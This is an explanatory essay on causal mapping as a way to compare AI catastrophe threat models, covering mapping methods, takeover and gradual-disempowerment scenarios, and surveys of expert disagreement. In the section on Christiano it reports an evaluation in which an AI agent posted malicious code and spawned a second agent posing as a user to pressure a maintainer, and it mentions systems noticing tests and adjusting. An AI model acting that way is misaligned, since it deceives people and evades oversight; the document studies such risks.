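# Group causal mapping and the disagreement over AI catastrophe scenarios

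## What a cause map is and why AI threat models are hard to compare

Causal mapping means drawing what a person or group believes causes what, as a diagram of items joined by arrows. Political scientists took it up in the 1970s to study how political leaders reason. Operational researchers, who apply formal methods to organisations' decisions, have since used it to help managers find out where they disagree about a problem. The dispute over whether advanced AI could bring about a catastrophe (human extinction, or something comparably bad and permanent) seems well suited to causal mapping, because the people in it hold long chains of causal belief and state them at very different levels of detail. Outsiders usually compare these people's final estimates of the probability of disaster.

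Two researchers might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% but have different catastrophes in mind. The first expects AI systems to acquire goals that their developers never intended, and to pursue them against human resistance. The second expects the systems to do exactly what their owners tell them, and fears what a small group of owners will tell them to do. A technique that made AI systems reliably obedient would remove most of the first researcher's worry and might well add to the second's.

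Researchers can also agree on most of a causal story and still reach very different estimates. For example, two might both believe that catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn, and both give four of those steps a 90% chance, provided the earlier ones have happened. They disagree about the fifth, which might be whether developers will fail to notice the danger in time. One thinks this is 90% likely and the other 10%. Multiplying the steps gives about 59% for the first researcher and under 7% for the second. Those totals make them look like an alarmist and a sceptic, but they could usefully discuss the one step that divides them. That step is a crux, a disagreement that would change someone's overall conclusion if it were settled.

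A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to catastrophe. Comparing threat models requires matching up their steps, which is hard when one author writes a story, another lists conditions, and a third objects to someone else's story. A cause map could serve as a common format.

### Concepts, links and signs

The basic definition of a cause map has hardly changed in fifty years. An arrow from C to E means that someone believes that C in some sense causally influences E. Powell, Copestake and Remnant (2023), in *Causal mapping for evaluators*, reviewed the variants in use and found no significant departure from this definition. A cause map is therefore primarily evidence about what a person believes, and whether the world works that way is a separate question. Mappers constantly shift between describing beliefs and describing the world, which is why Powell and colleagues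 compare them to Janus, the Roman god with two faces. Laukkanen (2012), in *Comparative Causal Mapping and CMAP3 Software in Qualitative Studies*, complains that some papers also use "cause map" for both the model in a person's head and the drawing of it. The term is best kept for the drawing.

Each item in the drawing is a concept, which can be a single word or a longer phrase. *A Causal Mapping Approach to Constructing Bayesian Networks* (Nadkarni and Shenoy, 2004) gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy a used car, whose concepts include "mileage" and "accident record of the car". Each arrow is a link, and most mappers give it a sign. A link is positive if more of the first concept brings more of the second, and negative if it brings less.

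The sign on an arrow records the direction of an effect, not whether the effect is good or bad, and people confuse the two. In *Comparative Cognitive Mapping Guidelines*, van Esch and Joosen (2015) describe respondents who drew a negative arrow from "the actions of the banks" to "recession" because they thought the banks had made the recession worse. Under the mapping rules, that arrow means the banks reduced the recession. The same mistake is likely in maps of AI risk, where half of the concepts are bad things.

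Suppose an analyst believes that competition between developers cuts the time they spend on safety testing, that more testing leaves fewer undetected flaws in released systems, and that more undetected flaws make catastrophe more likely. Her map has four concepts and three links. To turn it into a table, she lists the concepts down the side as causes and again along the top as effects, then enters +1 for a positive link, −1 for a negative link and 0 for no link.

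| Cause (row) / effect (column) | Competition | Testing | Flaws | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between developers | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent on safety testing | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Undetected flaws | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A path is a chain of links followed in the direction of the arrows, and its sign is the product of the signs along it. The path from competition to catastrophe has the sign (−1) × (−1) × (+1) = +1. So the analyst, if she is consistent, believes that competition makes catastrophe more likely, although she drew no arrow between the two. A path is positive if it has an even number of negative links, and otherwise negative. Van Esch and Joosen use this rule to work out whether a politician's map shows an idea such as the euro as good or bad, by following the paths from that idea to concepts such as "the general interest".

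For larger maps the table does the work. Call it A, and write a_ij for the entry in row i and column j. Multiplying A by itself gives a new table whose entries are

(A²)_ij = Σ_k a_ik a_kj,

which is the sum of the signs of all two-link paths from i to j. A third multiplication does the same for three-link paths. In the analyst's case A³ has a single non-zero entry, the +1 from competition to catastrophe.

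She now adds a fourth belief, that rivalry stops any one company from gaining power over everybody else and so makes catastrophe less likely. This puts a −1 in the top right-hand cell. There are now two paths from competition to catastrophe, a short negative one and a long positive one, and we can't tell from their signs alone which effect is stronger. Adding the two gives zero, the same total as if she saw no connection, so someone who reads only the total can't tell that she holds two opposed beliefs.

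Zeros in the original table need care too. Van Esch and Joosen give a link the sign 0 when a speaker explicitly denies that one thing affects another. In the ordinary table, a 0 also covers everything the speaker never mentioned, and people leave out a great deal. When the car buyer in Nadkarni and Shenoy's example saw the map drawn from a first interview, the buyer added three links, including the one from mileage to the car's performance. The buyer had presumably never thought mileage irrelevant; the link just hadn't come up in the interview. This matters in the AI dispute because a sceptic's position consists largely of denials. Someone who has studied whether a flawed system could escape its developers' control, and concluded that it could not, would get the same entry as someone who has never considered the matter.

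### What the signs leave out

People can say that a cause C made an effect E happen, was one factor among several, may have been necessary for it, or influenced it surprisingly little. Powell and colleagues note that mappers mostly do not try to code these differences. They record only that C somehow influences E, and perhaps whether the influence is positive or negative.

In the opening examples, the two researchers who agree on 20% would draw visibly different maps, so their false agreement would be obvious at once. The two at 59% and 7% would draw identical maps. That would show how much they share, but their disagreement is about how likely one step is, and a map that records only the sign of each arrow leaves that out.

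A plain map also doesn't show whether several causes must all be present or any one is enough, which can greatly change the probability of the outcome. With five independent causes, each 90% likely, the probability of disaster is about 59% if all five are required and nearly 100% if any one is enough.

Some mappers therefore put numbers on the links, making what is called a fuzzy cognitive map. For *Ecosystems in the Mind*, Özesmi asked villagers, officials and conservationists with a stake in a Turkish wetland to rate the strength of each link from −1 to 1, or as strong, medium or low. In a simplified example from that work, pollution affects the fish population with a strength of −1 and the amount of wetland with a strength of −0.2. These numbers are strengths of influence, not probabilities, so −0.2 does not mean a 20% chance that pollution will shrink the wetland.

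### Two origins and two purposes

Causal mapping grew out of mathematics and anthropology, and people have wanted different things from it ever since. Mathematicians had worked out the theory of directed graphs, and anthropologists had used graphs with signed arrows to describe their own view of social structures. According to Özesmi, the political scientist Robert Axelrod then applied signed graphs to what people assert, in *Structure of Decision* (1976). He wanted to capture the structure of a decision maker's stated beliefs about a particular problem, and the book tries the technique on five areas of policy. Working largely from documents, coders picked out the causal claims in what policy-makers had said or written and drew them, following rules set out in an appendix.

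Researchers can make a cause map from documents without the person's cooperation, even if the person is dead, but public statements may be strategic. Van Esch and Joosen, who still code leaders' speeches this way, acknowledge that such a map may reflect the positioning of a politician or a speechwriter, and say they do not aim to reveal inner thoughts. The same doubt applies to published arguments about AI risk, at least when the writer runs a company or is lobbying for a law.

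Colin Eden, an operational researcher at the University of Bath and later at Strathclyde, came to mapping from psychology. In *Using Causal Mapping in the Analysis of Semi-structured Interviews*, Pyrko and Dörfler trace his approach to the theory of personal constructs, which George Kelly published in 1955. Kelly held that people make sense of events and anticipate new ones through contrasts and similarities, and that each person has their own system of them. Two people can therefore interpret the same event differently, and a team that wants to act together has to build a shared way of interpreting what is coming.

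Eden's maps reflect this in the wording of their concepts, which often include a contrast. One example is "write a paper for AoM rather than miss the submission date" (AoM is the Academy of Management, whose annual meeting the paper was for). The contrast can change what a concept means. People who want to "slow down AI development rather than race" may be on the opposite side from people who want to "slow down AI development rather than stop it".

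Eden and colleagues built on this to develop Strategic Options Development and Analysis (SODA), a method for helping a group with a messy problem. A consultant interviews the members one by one, maps what each said, merges the maps and brings the result back to the group. Alternatively, the members build a map together in a meeting. Ackermann and Eden, in *Strategic options development and analysis*, describe its aim as a negotiated agreement about how to act. By that standard, a SODA map can succeed even if it doesn't accurately record anyone's beliefs, which Axelrod's kind of map must do.

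In a passage from 1988 that Özesmi quotes, Eden wrote that a "team map" made by combining individual maps no longer represents anyone's thinking and "does not belong to anyone". But Ackermann and Eden describe the finished SODA map as "owned" by the people whose language it uses. Both can be true if ownership comes from the group's work on the map and not from combining individual maps. Powell and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think a map that a group has agreed on can plausibly count as what the group thinks, but they are more doubtful about one that an analyst has assembled afterwards from separate maps. This is a serious limitation for the AI dispute, because its best-known participants have not met to agree on a map, and some might refuse to.

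### Argument maps and Bayesian networks

People who diagram the case for or against AI catastrophe can easily confuse what causes something with what is evidence for it. Nadkarni and Shenoy give the example of a car buyer who sees a dent and concludes that the car has probably been in an accident. The accident caused the dent, so in a cause map the arrow runs from accident to dent. But the buyer reasons from dent to accident, and a careless coder who hears "there is a dent, so it must have been in an accident" will draw the arrow backwards. If the buyer also says elsewhere that accidents cause dents, the map will contain both arrows. Together they form a feedback loop, a chain of links that returns to the concept where it began, even though nobody believes the loop exists. Similarly, an AI researcher might say that a system deceived its testers and must therefore have goals its developers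 did not intend. The deception is evidence for those goals, which are its supposed cause.

The buyer's inference belongs in an argument map, where boxes hold whole claims that somebody could accept or reject, and lines run from reasons and objections to the claims they bear on. Davies (2010), in *Concept mapping, mind mapping and argument mapping*, distinguishes these inferential links from causal ones, and points out that a diagram of the causes and effects of a financial crisis cannot include the claim that the United States should have intervened earlier. Likewise, a cause map can hold the beliefs about consequences behind the claim "Governments should halt the training of larger models", but not the claim itself or the argument for it. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, point out that argument maps also show, in a dispute, when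 an objection defeats one reason for a conclusion but leaves a separate reason intact.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of which items carry information about which others. Each item has a probability that depends on the items pointing to it, and the arrows need not be causal. A network containing only the dent and the accident can encode the same probabilities whichever way the arrow points. *A Bayesian network approach to making inferences in causal maps* (Nadkarni and Shenoy, 2001) draws one small example both as a cause map and as a network. A marketing expert believes that a fast-changing market shortens the life of products (a negative link), that longer product lives mean fewer launches (also negative), and that market leaders launch more (positive). From the cause map, we can conclude that a fast-changing market leads to more launches, but not how likely a high launch rate is. For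 the network, the paper adds a table of probabilities for each item. The probability of a high launch rate is 0.71 at first. It falls to 0.52 once we learn that the market is changing slowly, and to 0.34 once we also learn that the company is a follower.

These numbers require extra assumptions, because a missing arrow in a Bayesian network is also a claim. The marketing expert's network links the state of the market to launches only through product life. This commits the expert to the view that, once you know the product life and whether the company leads its market, also knowing the state of the market doesn't help predict launches. The analyst's first map of AI risk, read as a network, would imply that competition has no bearing on catastrophe once the extent of undetected flaws is known. She may never have considered that, let alone believed it.

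Unlike cause maps, Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops. If competition speeds up releases and each release intensifies competition, a cause map can show the loop directly. To represent it in a Bayesian network, someone has to split the concepts by date, so that competition this year affects releases this year, which affect competition next year.

A cause map is less demanding for the people whose beliefs it records than either of the other diagrams. They do not have to defend their claims or give a probability for every combination of circumstances, so it is a plausible first step with experts who disagree about nearly everything. It is still unclear whether cause maps can make rival catastrophe scenarios comparable, and how much they would distort people's views in the process. Matching two people's maps requires deciding that their different words stand for the same concept, and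 merging the maps can produce a causal story that neither person believes.

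## Where AI threat models agree and where they part

Three recent positions cover much of the dispute over AI catastrophe. The first is that AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended and take over. The second is that people will gradually lose their influence because economies and governments will stop needing them. The third is that the pace of AI's effects depends more on human and institutional change than on the power of the technology.

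### A sudden loss of control and a slow one

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI models on people's ratings of their answers, now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. On 9 November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), a takeover means that AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone trying to stop them, including Donald Trump, would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover in this sense need not kill anyone. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he regards the end of human self-determination as terrible even if no one did.

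The problem starts in training, where developers reward a model for high scores, which it can earn without having the goals they wanted it to have. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the example Christiano gave, from an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public site to complete its task. When a human maintainer stood in the way, it created a second agent that posed as a user of the software and helped persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. Testing may miss such behaviour because systems can notice they are being tested and adjust. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes a lecture in which Christiano said a more capable system could also recruit human allies. If a government then tried to shut the system down, the public might not know whether to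 blame the AI, the government or the company.

Christiano's estimates depend on what people do in the meantime. He told the Toronto audience that a takeover within three years is something like a coin flip if development goes on as fast as possible. In an interview a week later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within the year if there is no slowdown. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that a takeover is well over 30% likely once superintelligence exists (more than 10%, divided by a third). That fits his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting us control it. A critic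 who puts the one-year risk at 1% could be rejecting either the short timeline or the pessimism about control.

A map of Christiano's beliefs would also need a date. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

In the second position, catastrophe doesn't require an AI system to seize anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens has a reason to educate them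 and keep them productive, and it needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to have the same effect elsewhere.

Competition pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to AI. A company that insists on human oversight loses to one that relies on faster and cheaper AI systems, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. People might notice and resist, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing one social system puts a greater burden on another. For example, a state that supports everyone who has lost their job to AI gains economic power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. This process could continue until people can no longer influence events or even secure their own subsistence, even if every AI system does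 what its user asks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that methods for making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions are not enough.

This end state is close to Christiano's. In both, humans can no longer affect what happens, and many may die. Much of the disagreement is about how the world gets there. Christiano's scenario requires AI systems with unintended goals, but the one Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't.

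It is easy to oversimplify the gradual account in a diagram. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a flowchart in which AI capability leads to widespread use, which displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. The flowchart represents the economic part fairly but omits the feedback loops through politics and culture, and the argument that people couldn't reverse the process depends entirely on those loops.

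In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the feedback loops in this account, and in a similar one by Kasirzadeh, all make the danger worse. He says neither account allows for feedback that would limit it, such as people organising against AI as they see what it does to them. Including this in a cause map would mean adding a positive link from lost jobs to public opposition and a negative link from opposition to handing more jobs to AI. The criticism is a strong one, but Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance and judged that it would probably be too weak. A map of their account that left out resistance would wrongly suggest that they had overlooked it.

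### The pace of institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the third position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they doubt that society will change at the same speed. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years, so faster and safer ways of testing drugs would matter at least as much as better models. Two of the three had made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and contrasted this with treating it as something like a separate species.

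Kapoor and colleagues think that many heads of AI companies make the same mistake as some of the industry's fiercest critics. Both groups assume that superintelligence would overcome every organisational and legal obstacle, and therefore that only the speed of AI progress matters. Kapoor and colleagues prefer a broad set of defences, and call society's resilience the most neglected of them.

Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would do little to delay the takeover Christiano describes, since a system able to overpower governments need not wait for anyone to adopt it. A bottleneck in AI research itself would delay the takeover, and Kapoor and colleagues look for one there too. They report that AI has improved fast on tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the gap between these and open-ended tasks is growing. In their first tests of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers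 rejected the papers the agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, so their position on this bottleneck could change with the results.

The bottleneck argument works differently against gradual disempowerment, because slowness in handing authority to AI would prolong the process but would not by itself reverse it. The two groups disagree more directly about institutions. Kapoor and colleagues see them as an important source of stability and want to strengthen them through serious reform. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to drift away from human interests because the incentives that kept them serving those interests will weaken. Neither group thinks that aligning AI models is enough.

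### Causes and forecasts more than values

None of these people thinks that losing control of the future would be fine. If they are typical, the dispute is mainly about how the world works and only secondarily about what is good. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some systematic evidence on this. It used language models to extract the reasoning behind guests' opinions about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews often last two or three hours. The episodes run from April 2018 to March 2026.

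At each stage, two models worked independently, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. The models first summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. They then used the summary to extract the guest's conclusions, the premises behind each conclusion, and how the premises fitted together. The paper calls the result a reasoning chain, which typically has five premises.

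Every premise gets one of five labels. The argument of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, has examples of four:

- A *factual* premise describes how things are or were. Yampolskiy says that a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
- A *definitional* premise fixes what a term covers. He treats permanent control of superintelligence as a kind of perpetual safety machine.
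- A *forecast* describes how things will be. AI systems, he says, will eventually modify themselves.
- A *causal* premise says that one thing produces, prevents or changes another. A self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere, which makes it impossible to guarantee how it will behave.
- An *evaluative* premise says that something is good or bad, for example that human extinction would be unacceptable.

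People rarely state every premise their arguments depend on. The models supplied at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions, on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent.

On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82% of these, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The models then looked for the premises that clashed and sorted the clashes into derivatives, which would disappear if the speakers settled some other clash, and roots, which would not.

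Yampolskiy, for instance, disagrees on seven points with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated. Three of these are root disagreements: whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technology is relevant to a danger that allows no second chance. The other four, including whether improving an AI system makes it easier or harder to control, all depend on the first root.

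Across all the pairs, Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its base rate, which is its share of all the premises in the two chains. If people disagreed about each type in proportion to how much they talked about it, the two columns below would match.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
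| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the rest. Guests talk about present and past facts more than anything else but disagree about them comparatively little, and the same is true of values to a lesser degree. Causal claims and forecasts together make up about two-thirds of the roots. This is encouraging for causal mapping, because a cause map directly records causal claims, the largest category. It handles forecasts, the second largest, less well, because a diagram of what influences what has no obvious place for a claim like "Superintelligence will arrive gradually".

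The guests may disagree about values without saying so. The procedure was meant to capture unstated values, and 42.5% of the evaluative premises the models recorded were unstated. In the debate over AI companions, by contrast, the same procedure found that disputes about values and definitions were more common than their base rates. That sample was small and the excess wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the method can detect disagreements over values.

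A root disagreement is not necessarily a crux. LeCun reaches his conclusion by three parallel routes, so he could concede a root disagreement on one of them and still believe the risks are manageable. Somebody would have to ask him whether a particular disagreement is a crux.

The human checks cover only part of the procedure. Two doctoral students extracted chains by hand from 30 of the summaries and then reviewed the chains the models had extracted from the same summaries. In the first round, in November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains. After revisions to the procedure, they accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. The students worked from summaries that language models had written, not from the recordings, and the second round used the same 30 summaries as the first. Most importantly, they reviewed only how the models extracted each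 person's argument. The headline percentages also depend on how the models classified clashes between arguments, and for that stage the paper reports how often the models agreed with one another.

The guests of one podcast are also an unusual sample. Fridman chose them, and many are technologists. People speaking in public may not give their real reasons, though Koçak and colleagues claim only to analyse expressed reasoning. Most of the pairs never talked to each other, and some of their disagreements might have turned out to be misunderstandings if they had.

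### What happens when the two sides talk

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, arranged such conversations. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned group consisted of experts on AI and related subjects, and the sceptical group mainly of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The 22 participants read, argued and forecast for about eight weeks.

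At the start, the median member of the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants did not attribute their changes of mind to the discussions.

The participants also looked for cruxes whose answers would be known by 2030. A question is useful if people are unsure of the answer and learning it would change their estimates a lot. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow a gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one.

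The two groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes, which included a large fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. The broader outcomes must explain some of this agreement, and the longer period probably explains some too, in which case part of the dispute about 2100 is about timing. Two people who disagree about timing could draw the same cause map, because its arrows don't show how long anything takes.

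Josh Rosenberg and colleagues published a journal version in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Koçak and colleagues cite it in support of their own finding, since its opponents also disagreed more about causal models and forecasts than about morals. Agreement between two such different methods lends the finding some support. But 22 people is a very small sample, and their estimates date from 2023, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say after the developments that alarmed Christiano.

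### Tools or agents

Podcast guests and hand-picked debaters may hold tidier views than most researchers do. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements that Field drew from earlier interviews with AI researchers.

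The answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Overall, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, 35% that we can always turn them off, and 51% that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge.

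The clusters are looser than labels such as "doomer" and "sceptic" suggest. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since someone can think Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% is far too high and still want people working on the problem. Neither label fits this person, whose causal map might be the most interesting one to see.

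Severin Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about the ideas of AI safety research. Of all the experts, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that advanced AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. He infers that explaining such concepts more clearly would help. That may be true, but people who already think the risk negligible have little reason to read about it, so their lack of concern could just as easily be the cause of their unfamiliarity as the result. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

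Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in the subject were presumably more likely to reply. Comparisons between professions are even less reliable. The safety researchers disagreed very strongly that we can always turn AI off (an average of 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.93 for academics), but judging by the averages in the paper, there seem to have been only seven of them.

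In the paper's diagram of the main beliefs, a line between two statements means that people who agree with one tend to agree, or disagree, with the other. The diagram resembles a cause map, but respondents had no chance to say what they thought caused what. Someone might believe that we can always turn AI off because it will have no goals of its own, or because data centres need electricity. The survey answers don't show which reason someone has, and changing their mind would take different evidence in each case.

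### Three small maps

The three simplified maps below illustrate what causal maps of such positions might look like. Nobody named here drew or approved them. Together, the maps contain seven distinct concepts.

| Map | Cause | Sign | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Competition between developers | + | Early release of capable systems |
| Takeover | Early release of capable systems | + | AI acting on unintended goals |
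| Takeover | AI acting on unintended goals | + | Loss of human control |
| Gradual loss | Competition between developers | + | Human roles handed to AI |
| Gradual loss | Human roles handed to AI | − | Institutions' dependence on people |
| Gradual loss | Institutions' dependence on people | − | Loss of human control |
| Sceptical | Early release of capable systems | + | Faults found and fixed |
| Sceptical | Faults found and fixed | − | Loss of human control |

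In the takeover map, competition makes developers release capable systems early, more of those systems act on goals nobody intended, and humans lose control. All three links are positive, so the path is positive. The gradual-loss map also leads from competition to loss of control, but two of its links are negative. Competition leads to human roles being handed to AI, which lowers institutions' dependence on people, and lower dependence makes loss of control more likely. The two negative links cancel, so this path is positive too. The holders of each map therefore believe that competition makes loss of control more likely, although the maps share no intermediate concepts.

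The sceptical map starts from early release, which helps developers find and fix more faults and so makes loss of control less likely. The path from early release to loss of control is therefore negative in this map, but positive in the takeover map. LeCun makes the nearest real argument. He expects engineers to add safeguards step by step as systems improve, much as they refined turbojets over decades. Kapoor and colleagues hold a different view, and a map of it would need concepts for how fast organisations change.

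Reducing each position to two or three arrows leaves out detail. Christiano thinks a system could be beyond human control even if its developers trained it entirely inside a data centre, so early release matters less to him than it does in the takeover map. The shared wording also hides differences. "Early release" suggests skipped safety tests to someone who fears a takeover, but to a sceptic it may mean releasing each modest improvement as soon as it is ready. "Loss of human control" could take a few months or several decades. The example treats each phrase as if it meant the same thing in every map.

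## Drawing out each person's map

An outsider drew the three small maps of takeover, gradual loss and scepticism, and chose phrases like "early release" that the people being mapped might never use. A mapper can find out what someone believes by interviewing them, asking them to connect concepts from a list, letting them draw freehand, or coding what they have already written. The method affects what ends up on the map.

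### The open interview

Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann's interviews start with an open question and let the interviewee decide which concepts matter. Suppose a mapper asks an AI safety researcher what could go wrong over the next ten years. She answers that companies will cut corners on testing because each fears that a rival will release first. The mapper writes down "fear that a rival will release first" and "cut corners on testing", and draws an arrow from the first to the second, meaning "may lead to". Pyrko and Dörfler, who used the technique on interviews with National Health Service staff in Scotland, looked for such links in words like "because", "in order to" and "and so". They kept to the interviewees' own language and focused mainly on actions. "Inadequate safety culture" would be a poor label for what the researcher said, because it is the mapper's diagnosis.

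The mapper then asks, "Cut corners rather than what?" The participant might say "rather than delay the release" or "rather than let outsiders do the testing", and those complaints call for different remedies. The contrast also changes how to read a minus sign, which now points to the second half of the phrase. One of the Scottish maps has a negative link from showing people the value of a website to "talk by email rather than use the dedicated website", meaning that people who see the site's value will tend to use it.

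Two more questions extend the map. Asking "Why does that matter?" brings out outcomes. The researcher says that dangerous behaviour will go unnoticed, then that a system might escape its developers' control, and so on until she reaches something she considers bad in itself. Asking "How would that come about?" brings out causes, such as investors who reward whoever releases first. In a finished map, the links into a statement show how it could happen and the links out of it show why it matters. The mapper should also ask a sceptic what would stop the bad outcome, because otherwise most of the sceptic's beliefs may never come up.

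Experienced mappers draw the map during the interview, so they notice gaps while they can still ask about them. Pyrko and Dörfler's mapper was new to the technique and worked from recordings afterwards. Pyrko and Dörfler recommend listening to the recording over reading a transcript, because tone of voice helps show which statements matter to the speaker.

The mapper then tidies the map by checking the wording and each arrow's direction, making sure that specific statements lead to general ones, and connecting any statement that leads nowhere but isn't an outcome. The mapper also deletes summary arrows. If the map already runs from A to B to C, an arrow straight from A to C usually repeats the same argument. But the researcher might believe that competition causes accidents by reducing testing and in another way, such as by making companies secretive. Deleting the direct arrow would then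 erase that second belief, so it is worth asking her first.

Finally, the interviewee checks the map and can add or correct links. Mappers may add links of their own, but Pyrko and Dörfler put these in a different colour to distinguish them from the interviewee's. Even a checked map is an incomplete record of what someone thinks, because people often work out their views by talking, and an interview about one problem brings out only some of them.

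A mapper's skill greatly affects how many statements they record. In the first attempts at the Scottish maps, the mapper recorded about 35 statements per hour of interview. After redoing the maps twice and going back to the literature on the method, the same person recorded 70 to 100. Pyrko and Dörfler think beginners lump statements together and skip whatever seems irrelevant. If a beginner mapped the AI sceptics and an expert mapped the pessimists, the sceptics would appear to have given the matter half as much thought.

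The technique has been used in at least one exercise that resembles the AI problem. In *Cognitive mapping expert views for policy analysis in the public sector*, Eden and Ackermann (2004) describe using it for the prison department of the UK Home Office to collect and compare many experts' views on a major policy issue.

### Fixed lists and judging pairs

Other researchers give everyone the same concepts. Powell and colleagues describe an early example from 1977, Bougon and colleagues' study of the Utrecht Jazz Orchestra. Bougon and colleagues interviewed the musicians to compile a list of concepts, then asked each musician which concepts affected which and in what direction. Comparing two such maps only requires comparing two tables, cell by cell.

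Markóczy and Goldberg (1995), in *A Method for Eliciting and Comparing Causal Maps*, set out a replicable procedure in which people choose concepts from a common pool and judge how those concepts influence one another. They argue that comparing maps systematically requires eliciting them systematically. Someone still has to decide what goes into the pool and how to interpret missing information, but the procedure makes those decisions explicit, so critics can object to them.

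Judging pairs is hard work because n concepts form n(n − 1) ordered pairs. "Does A affect B?" and "Does B affect A?" are separate questions.

| Concepts | Ordered pairs | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 15 minutes |
| 20 | 380 | 63 minutes |
| 40 | 1,560 | 4 hours 20 minutes |

Ten seconds is an optimistic estimate for answering a question like whether public opposition affects the discovery of faults. A busy expert might manage 20 concepts, which is few for a detailed threat model.

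*Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field* (Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown, 2004) compared pairwise judgement with a freehand approach. The pairwise maps were more elaborate, but participants found the pairwise task harder and less engaging, and thought it represented their views less well.

Judging every pair may produce a more elaborate map because it reminds people of beliefs they would otherwise forget to mention. It may also lead them to report indirect effects as direct. The analyst in the first example drew three links, from competition to testing to flaws to catastrophe. If asked whether competition affects flaws, she would truthfully say yes. If she did the same for every pair, she would end up with six links without having expressed any new beliefs. Participants felt that the freehand approach represented them better, which fits this second explanation, though they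 may simply have preferred the easier task.

Pairwise judgement has an important advantage for the AI dispute because it records a sceptic's denial as a "no", whereas a freehand map usually leaves it blank.

A fixed list also imposes a vocabulary. Suppose someone who fears a takeover draws up the list and includes "deception by AI systems", "self-preservation" and "escape from the developer's servers". Someone who worries that governments will stop needing their citizens can't express that with these concepts, but can still fill in all the cells. That person's map would look like a weak version of the takeover story.

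Free elicitation avoids this but makes maps hard to compare, because few people choose the same words. It also produces larger maps for people who talk longer, so counting concepts or links would partly measure how long each person spoke. At the Scottish mapper's later rate, someone who talks for two hours would contribute 140 to 200 statements, while someone who makes the same case in 40 minutes would contribute about 45 to 65.

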